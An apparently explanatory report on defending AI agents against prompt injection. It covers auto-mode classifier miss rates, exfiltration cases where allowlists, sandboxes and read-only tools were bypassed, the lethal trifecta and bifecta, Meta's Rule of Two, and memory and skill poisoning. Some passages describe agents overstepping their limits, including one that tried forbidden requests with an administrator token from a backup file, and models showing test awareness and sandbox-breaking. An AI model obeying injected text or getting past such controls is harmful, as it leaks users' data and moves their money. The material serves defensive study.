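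Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 253 actions in auto mode. A second Claude model, with some human checking, judged that 142 of them should have been blocked. Auto mode let through 115 of those, or 81.0%, and wrongly blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable actions. It missed so many partly because it allows edits to project files without consulting the classifier, and 93 of the actions were such edits. The agent could often get the same result by editing a file as by running a command. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the bad actions among the 160 it did check.

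The requests were ambiguous by design, so reasonable people might disagree about some of the verdicts. The test also used an older model than those in the Trajectory Labs test, and it measured how auto mode handles unclear permission rather than injection. Its results therefore can't be compared directly with those of the 720 injection attempts.

| Test | What auto mode had to stop | Share it missed |
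|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | Injections in 72 scenarios | 0% |
| Apollo Research, after the improvements | Attacks inserted into records of coding sessions | 7% |
| Anthropic's study with 1,053 testers | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic's test in March 2026 | Real cases of overreach | 17% |
| AmPermBench | Actions beyond what an ambiguous request allowed | 81.0% |

The first test started with hostile text, so the agent's own resistance counted towards the result. The others started with a harmful action that an agent had already proposed or researchers had inserted, so they are closer to what happens after an attacker has fooled the agent.

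Multiplying the two kinds of rate assumes that the agent and the classifier fail independently. Under that assumption, if 0.09% of injections fool the agent and the classifier misses 7% of the resulting actions, about one injection in 16,000 would succeed. But an attacker who gets the agent to propose something that looks like ordinary work makes both failures likely at once.

### Harm without an obeyed instruction

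In August 2026, researchers reported breaking Claude Code's auto mode in tests with small samples. Willison (2026) discussed one case in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. A reader later pointed out that it wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a malicious instruction from the website. Willison agreed, added a correction, and called the case a "confused environment attack", in which the agent's surroundings make an ordinary action harmful.

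Companies train models to ignore instructions in outside text, and almost all the figures above measure how often models follow them anyway. A model could pass every one of these tests and still run a stranger's program that does something its description doesn't mention.

The user's own request can lead to the same result. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked Claude Code to deploy a project by running a tool in the project folder. Auto mode allowed the command because the user had requested it, but the tool also overwrote a source file. In a second case, a command to update a database also deleted three tables. Comparing either command with the user's wishes gives no grounds for blocking it, because the harmful step is inside the program that the command runs.

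*Shall We Approve?* proposes that software run the command in a sandbox and give the approving model a short report of what changed. In both cases, the report was enough for the model to block the command, and the agent then finished the job safely in another way. The median decision took 3.2 seconds. The report gives the approving model more information, but a program that behaved well in the sandbox and badly afterwards could presumably still mislead it.

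Rules in code don't require anyone to predict what the program will do. Willison recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no credentials. A hostile program there could still damage the project, but it would have little to steal and few places to send data.

*Ajar* (2026) presents a defence with a range of possible tool calls and records which ones the defence would allow, so it too measures something other than obeyed instructions. When the researchers put the instruction to make a call in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call they presented. This is consistent with its design, because the classifier treats the user's messages as evidence of consent. If the support company's software pasted each ticket into the user's message, a customer could therefore give consent on the company's behalf.

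### The gate's zero and the agents' low rate

Two systems can have no recorded harmful actions for different reasons. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) distinguished between these reasons in an experiment with coding agents. The agents had a file of written rules, and in some runs a gate in code also blocked forbidden requests.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports that agents with a neutral instruction file and no gate crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. With the gate, agents made forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate refused all 11 requests. In one of those steps, an agent tried seven times, using every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The paper credits the gate for blocking the requests and the agents for the low rate of attempts.

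The numbers are small, and the experiment was not mainly about outside attackers. Still, the two zeros differ if the model obeys the attacker, as Willison assumes. The gate's result would still be zero as long as the gate had no holes, but the three Claude models' result would not, because it depends on their refusing. On this reading, a low attack rate makes an attack on an agent with all three conditions less likely to succeed, but it doesn't remove a condition. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm one successful attack would do.

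### A test that could settle it

No test can prove that a model will never fail. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can only try as hard as possible to break a defence and not manage it. A repeatable break, on the other hand, would show at once that the model's low rate can't protect against an attacker who knows about it. A convincing test should therefore make such a break as likely as possible:

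- An organization without a stake in the result should choose the attackers and pay them for success.
- The attackers should get a full description of the defences and their own copy of the exact version under test, with months to practise on it.
- They should include skilled people as well as software, since people broke scenarios that the automated search didn't.
- Some attacks should contain no instructions at all and work only through the programs and files that the agent uses.
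- The results should count different attacks separately from repeated runs of the same one.

To bring the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate down to 0.01%, testers would need about 30,000 independent attempts without a success, more than 40 times as many as Trajectory Labs made against each model. Ten runs each of 3,000 similar scenarios wouldn't be enough, because those attempts wouldn't be independent.

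The testers should also run the same attacks against a second version of the agent in which code removes one condition, for instance by blocking network access. Comparing data thefts and completed tasks across the two versions would settle the disagreement between Willison and Anthropic more directly than any attack rate alone. If the first version lost no data and did much more work, Willison's advice to remove a condition would look too restrictive. The lost work would look justified if attackers found a reliable way into the first version only.

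Models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Testers could reduce the problem by hiding attacks among ordinary work, with invented private data as the target. They would have to repeat the test whenever the model or its classifier changed, which now happens every few months.

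The support company can estimate its own losses at different attack success rates without waiting for such a test. If it receives 1,000 independent hostile tickets a year and the true success rate is 0.01%, it has about a 10% chance of at least one theft each year. If code limits each lookup to the customer who wrote the ticket, an attacker can't use that lookup to steal somebody else's order, and the company relies on the low rate only to limit smaller harms, such as a wrongly promised discount. If the agent can read the whole customer table, the same 10% is the chance of a theft that could expose any record in it.

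## What still gets through when one condition is removed?

Limiting each lookup in code protects Tom's order only if an attacker has no other way to reach it. Several companies restricted how their agents could send data out and later learned that it could still leak. Other attacks, such as a fraudulent refund, don't need all three conditions, so they can succeed even after a developer has completely removed one.

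### Leaks through restricted channels

Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reported EchoLeak, a critical flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. EchoLeak let an attacker steal emails, Teams conversations and SharePoint files by sending the victim one malicious email. According to the technology site PUPUWEB, the victim didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, the month before Goldman's report.

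In other products, researchers got data past a specific restriction:

| Product and date of report | Restriction | Why data could still get out | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | Images only from approved domains | One approved domain had expired, so an outsider could register it | Salesforce corrected the list and blocked links to untrusted domains |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Network access only to approved sites | Anthropic's own service was on the list, and anyone can open an account there | Anthropic was deploying an update, but its completion is unconfirmed |
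| Copilot Cowork's messages, May 2026 | A person approves outgoing messages | Messages to the user needed no approval and could load outside images | None reported |
| Claude's web fetch tool, July 2026 | No addresses that Claude composed itself | Claude could choose among links that an attacker had prepared | Anthropic stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages |
| Copilot Cowork's sandbox, August 2026 | No direct network access | A file service outside the sandbox fetched any address it received | Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated the flaw |

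Salesforce and Anthropic had each approved a destination where an attacker could collect data. Checking for expired domains would not have caught the Anthropic address, which was genuine and well maintained. Claude Cowork is an agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine with its own network rules. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a test in which a hostile document led Cowork to upload a confidential loan file to an attacker's Anthropic account without asking the user for approval. The main test used Claude Haiku, a small model, but in a separate test the stronger Opus 4.5 uploaded customer records.

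Johann Rehberger had already found this weakness in Claude's chat app. In *Claude Pirate*, mbgsec (2025) commented that Claude trusted Anthropic's address even though anyone can register there. Rehberger had also found that Claude often refused hostile instructions containing a visible access key. mbgsec called this a soft boundary because code could detect most such keys by their pattern and block them every time.

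TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic was updating the virtual machine to restrict access to files. This would reduce the data at risk, but it wouldn't by itself stop an upload to a stranger's account. A rule that checks the account as well as the address would block that upload.

Stripe, a payments company, can apply this kind of rule. Its agents connect to outside services through a central proxy, according to ai-era's *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta (Without Ruining Your Agents)* (2026), a set of notes on a March 2026 talk by Andrew Bullen, Stripe's head of AI security. The proxy can block an agent from writing to a Google Docs or Figma account outside Stripe. Without such a rule, an agent could leak data by writing it into a public document.

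Google's coding tool Antigravity had the same fault as Cowork. Willison noted in November 2025 that its default list of approved sites included a service where anyone can create an address and read the requests sent to it. A list of approved commands can fail for a similar reason. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), Pillar Security researcher Ariel Fogel warns that such lists have made some attacks easier because they already permitted the commands the attacker needed.

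An approved destination can also leak data by forwarding it. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* describes a later leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which restricted images to approved sites. Those sites included Bing's image search, which fetched any address it was given and so could pass stolen data to an attacker. Another safeguard made Copilot's answers harmless to display, but only after Copilot had finished writing, so the browser could load an image while the answer was still appearing.

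Copilot Cowork's sandbox failed because of a service that copied files in and out. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* (2026) explains that hostile code inside the sandbox could make this service contact an attacker's server. The attacker could then send commands and receive emails, files and chat history. Pressing the stop button didn't necessarily end the attack, because programs already running in the background continued.

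Copilot Cowork could leak files through messages to its own user, and the leak did not depend on a list of destinations. Microsoft had exempted these messages from approval, presumably because they seemed harmless, but images in them could send an attacker links for downloading the user's files. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports that the attack worked in all five trials and describes the weakness as a design risk, not a specific bug. Administrators can block downloads from SharePoint, but people then can't open the protected files in the Word or Excel apps.

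### A tool that only reads

Claude's web fetch tool could request pages but not submit anything to them. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) describes how the researcher Ayush Paul still used it to obtain a user's name, home city and employer from Claude's memory of earlier conversations. An Anthropic rule prevented Claude from writing this information into a new web address, but Claude could still reveal it through the links it chose to follow.

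The owner of a website can see which pages a visitor requests, so a tool that only reads can still send data out. dyb's *The Read-Only Lie* argues that Anthropic closed this channel without removing the underlying condition. Notion's agent had a similar weakness in September 2025. Its search tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms, so a hostile PDF could make the agent send a client list to an attacker's site. A developer who removed every tool with "send" or "write" in its name would have missed both channels.

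### The test for a closed channel

A closed channel has to stay closed even when the model does everything an attacker wants. Let *s* be the private data, *a* whatever the attacker plants, and *O*(*s*, *a*) everything the attacker can observe afterwards, including replies, server logs and the contents of his own accounts. Leaving aside random variation in the model's output, the channel is closed if

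*O*(*s*, *a*) = *O*(*s*′, *a*) for every *a* and any two possible values *s* and *s*′

The attacker must observe the same thing whatever the private data contains. This is a form of noninterference, the property that Garby and colleagues proved for their programming language. Web fetch violated this requirement because the pages Claude requested depended on the user's details. Cowork violated it because files from the user's folder could appear in the attacker's account.

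Few useful agents pass the test exactly, since even the decision to contact a site can depend on private data. A developer may therefore settle for limiting the leak. An attacker who can observe at most *N* outcomes learns at most log₂ *N* bits. One choice among 32 links reveals up to five bits, roughly one letter. Twenty such choices can reveal 100 bits, enough for a short name and an employer, so the limit has to cover the whole session.

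The support company has to apply the test separately for each customer. What Maya receives may depend on her order but not on Tom's. A lookup limited in code to the logged-in customer passes this test.

For an ordinary outward channel, the developer should check that:

- no outsider can register an approved destination, open an account there or read its logs;
- no approved destination forwards requests elsewhere;
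- an attacker can't learn private data from which addresses the agent chooses;
- the programs that display or store the agent's output don't contact other sites;
- the restriction covers every program the agent starts and applies from the first word of output.

Some channels are acceptable only if the company trusts a supplier. Stripe's agents search the web through OpenAI, which returns cached results without contacting the live sites. Bullen conceded that this doesn't keep the data inside Stripe, because the search terms still go to OpenAI. Using cached results prevents an attacker's website from receiving them, as long as OpenAI doesn't pass them on. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode also relies on cached pages, but its users have already given OpenAI their conversations, so their data reaches no new recipient.

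A channel can also reopen when somebody changes the software. Stripe labels every internal service as an agent if it uses a language model, and can easily identify these services because their requests to models go through a known proxy. An automatic check then prevents developers from giving such a service outside network access without a special review. At the time of the talk, Stripe had no solution for agents that bypass the rules attached to individual tools by writing their own code to contact internal services. It was considering a proxy for all connections out of the agents' sandboxes.

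### The lethal bifecta

Bullen's talk also covered attacks that don't need a way to send data out. He calls the combination of untrusted content and a sensitive action the "lethal bifecta". ai-era's *Lethal Bifecta* defines a sensitive action as a write, communication or destructive act with material consequences. An attacker who can influence what the agent reads may be able to trigger such an action without needing any private data.

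Blue41, a company that sells monitoring for agents, gives the example of an insurer's agent that reads claims and can pay them. A fraudulent claim contains hidden instructions to approve it and send €4,800 to the attacker's account. If the agent obeys, the insurer loses the money even though no confidential information has leaked. Restricting which websites the agent can contact wouldn't help, because the payment system is a legitimate destination.

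Coding agents have the same weakness if they can run programs. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes tests by Rehberger in which the agent, asked to summarize a hostile web page, ran the attacker's code up to 80% of the time. The attack needed only the untrusted page and the ability to run code, though private data on the machine would have increased the damage. Anthropic told Rehberger the behaviour was working as designed.

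Stripe considers it impractical to keep untrusted content away from its agents, so it requires human review of sensitive actions. Bullen's rule of thumb is that these include any write to a production system, any broad communication and any sent message. Each tool's developer records whether the tool can change production systems, how sensitive its data is and whether it broadcasts information inside the company. The software uses these records to determine which calls need human approval.

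Anthropic's 1,053 testers showed how poor such review can be. Bullen recognizes the danger and wants fewer interruptions. He suggests collecting approvals in a queue while the agent continues with other work. If the company can undo a change, the agent could make it immediately and let a person reverse it. He also mentions a second model that would object to a bad action before it reached the reviewer.

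The support company could make refunds less dangerous without requiring an employee's approval if code allowed them only for orders that the warehouse has marked as returned, and only up to the price paid. An agent under an attacker's control could still refund a real return too early or in the wrong situation, but it couldn't invent a payment. An employee would still have to decide on the sofa customer's request for a lower price, because no warehouse record can settle it.

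### Willison's objection and Meta's reply

Meta's Rule of Two lets an agent have two of its three properties without supervision. The rule seemed to permit the lethal bifecta of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state, because Meta's original diagram labelled every combination of two properties "Safe".

Willison first praised the rule for covering changes of state as well as data theft, but then objected that this pair was not safe. He wrote that an exception for the pair would solve the problem but spoil the simplicity that made the rule attractive.

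One of the people behind the rule replied that the second property covers any sensitive system, not only private data. An agent without that property may make any change that doesn't affect the user's security, for example in a tight sandbox or on a copy isolated from production. Meta also changed the diagram to label the pairs "lower risk" and described the rule as a minimum standard.

On this reading, the insurer's agent, like a support agent with a refund tool, has all three of Meta's properties and needs supervision. The same is true of every case of the lethal bifecta in which the action affects a sensitive system. Meta's clarification therefore answers Willison's main point, although the original label was misleading.

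The rule now depends heavily on what a developer considers sensitive. Suppose the support company lets an agent read public complaints and post replies on its social media account. The account contains no customer records, so a developer might conclude that the agent lacks the second property. But an attacker could use the agent to post a fraudulent link under the company's name. Meta warns that the rule doesn't protect against every threat and leaves some, including spam and excessive privileges, to other controls.

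An attacker can also do harm by making an agent send too many requests. In another of Blue41's examples, hostile text makes the insurer's agent look up every earlier claim and retry each failure. The lookup service charges for every request and eventually blocks the insurer, so honest customers can't get their claims processed. The support company could cap the agent at five parcel-tracking lookups per ticket. If each lookup cost 2p, 1,000 hostile tickets could then add at most £100 to the bill.

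Untrusted content can do harm even when the model has no tools, if someone relies on the model's answer. In the hospital study, injected text changed the reported diagnosis in most of the successful attacks on the redesigned system. Misinformation in a medical report is a serious outcome, although Meta classes misinformation in an agent's response as lower-consequence, which may be true for uses such as holiday recommendations.

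### Memory that brings the conditions back together

Meta counts an agent's properties within one session, but starting a new session doesn't erase notes the agent saved. One commentator couldn't tell from Meta's wording whether changing state includes changing the agent's own internal state.

Removing one condition from each session may not be enough if the sessions share notes. Suppose a support agent without access to accounts reads tickets on Monday, replies to general questions and saves notes about customers' preferences. On Tuesday, another session looks up accounts and emails customers about delayed orders. It doesn't read tickets, but it reads the notes. If a hostile ticket led Monday's agent to save an instruction as a "preference", Tuesday's agent, which can access accounts and send email, could follow it.

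The notes can also carry private data to an agent that reads untrusted content. If Tuesday's agent saves a log with customers' addresses and Wednesday's ticket-reading agent opens it, instructions in a new ticket could lead that agent to send the addresses out.

| Session | Conditions from its own tools | What it reads from memory | Conditions in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: answers general tickets | Untrusted content, external action | Nothing | Untrusted content, external action |
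| Tuesday: emails customers about delays | Private data, external action | Monday's notes | All three |
| Wednesday: answers general tickets | Untrusted content, external action | Tuesday's log | All three |

Bernstein's check, which combines the conditions of an agent's tools, would pass each of these sessions if nobody had tagged the memory. A better check would also count what a session inherits. Let *c*(*j*) be the conditions from the tools of session *j*, and let *D* contain private data and untrusted content, the two conditions that saved text can carry. If session *j* reads something that session *i* wrote, the conditions in effect are

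*E*(*j*) = *c*(*j*) ∪ (*E*(*i*) ∩ *D*)

with a further term for every other session whose output it reads. External action is missing from *D* because reading a note doesn't give an agent a new tool.

The same analysis applies to several agents working together. An agent that reads tickets may pass a summary to an agent with account access, which may pass a draft to an agent that sends email. Peters-Gill and colleagues' attack on a notification agent used such a chain. Each agent can look acceptable by itself, so someone has to check every path from outside text through private data to an external action.

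ForcedLeak, the Salesforce case, shows that stored text is a practical danger. The attacker entered hostile text in a web form for sales enquiries, and it stayed in the company's customer database until an employee asked the agent about that enquiry. A developer who trusted the database because it belonged to the company would have overlooked this text.

Researchers have also attacked memory directly. spbavarva's *Cisco Discovers Memory Vulnerability in Anthropic AI Agent Framework* reports that Cisco researchers found a way to poison memory files that persist across conversations. Anthropic has patched that flaw. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* (2026) describes another attack on Claude's stored memory, which was reported to Anthropic in March 2026.

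Memory can also supply the private data. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* reports that an attacker could reach the conversation history and memory in a default Claude chat, even if the user had not connected a mailbox or folder. Anthropic fixed the injection route but was still addressing the remaining issues when Oasis Security published its findings.

Skills raise a similar problem. A skill is a saved set of instructions, sometimes with programs attached, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In PromptArmor's test of Copilot Cowork's messages, the hostile text was five lines of an 81-line skill. Copilot Cowork loads skills automatically from a folder in the user's online storage, and PromptArmor notes that administrators have limited oversight of them. If the user schedules a weekly task that uses a poisoned skill, the attack can repeat each time the task runs, with nobody watching.

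People often download skills written by strangers. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a classification of agent platforms, cites an audit of the skill marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. The audit found that 341 of the 2,857 skills, about 12%, were malicious. A company should therefore review a skill as it would any other program before installing it.

The support company can limit what its agents remember. If an agent may save only a contact method (email or phone) and one of ten languages, there are 2 × 10 = 20 possible notes, and none contains an instruction. But the agent then can't remember that a customer wants parcels left at the back door. A less restrictive option is to keep free-text notes separately for each customer and load them only with that customer's records. Maya could still leave a hostile note, but it would influence only sessions that lack Tom's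 data. For notes that are needed in other customers' sessions, the harness can preserve the source labels, so that Tuesday's session treats Monday's text as untrusted.

### Longer lists of dangerous properties

Some specialists have responded to these gaps by changing the list of conditions. In TechTarget's *The agentic AI 'lethal trifecta'*, the analyst John Burke writes that the field has no agreed definition of the trifecta and that experts choose different sets of three properties. His alternatives include the power to change other company systems, long-term planning without renewed human approval, self-improvement, speed that overwhelms human oversight, unpredictable outputs and costs, and superhuman persuasiveness.

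These properties can all matter to a company, but Willison's advice to remove one doesn't apply to Burke's list. That advice works because data theft by prompt injection requires every part of the trifecta. An attacker can't steal private data if the agent has no access to it or no way to send it out. An agent that works slowly and has predictable costs can still leak a customer's address.

Li and colleagues make a smaller change by widening the third condition to cover acting on external services as well as communicating with them, which brings in payments and software installation. But they still describe the danger as a combination of all three conditions. An agent that pays fraudulent claims without reading private data meets only two, so it would pass a check based on their definition.

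Willison's original list described only data theft, which is the best defence of it. In November 2025, he wrote that the trifecta explained one class of attacks and did not cover other, "even nastier" risks. Blue41 agrees that he defined its scope clearly, and objects mainly to people using it as a complete model. Fogel considers the trifecta and the Rule of Two useful for limiting damage but not complete defences.

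Separate short lists for separate harms preserve the advantage of the trifecta, because removing any item from a list prevents that harm:

| Harm | What an attack needs | A limit for the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft | Private data, untrusted content, an outward channel | Lookups return only the logged-in customer's records |
| Unauthorized action | Untrusted content, a sensitive action | Refunds only for orders marked as returned |
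| Exhausted service | Untrusted content, a costly or limited tool | At most five tracking lookups per ticket |
| Misleading answer | Untrusted content, a reader who relies on the answer | Code copies the order status into the reply |

Blue41 proposes a more general approach, which is to list each source of data and each "consequential sink" (a tool the agent can use to affect the world), then look for paths from untrusted sources to those sinks. This covers every row of the table except the misleading answer, where a person takes the harmful action. It resembles the information-flow control in Microsoft's Agent Framework, which Blue41 criticizes because developers must declare the labels and policies before the agent runs.

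Blue41 sells software that monitors the paths an agent takes in use. This could reveal a connection nobody anticipated, such as one between a web form and a refund tool. But unless the software also holds the payment, the refund may go out before anyone reads the alert.
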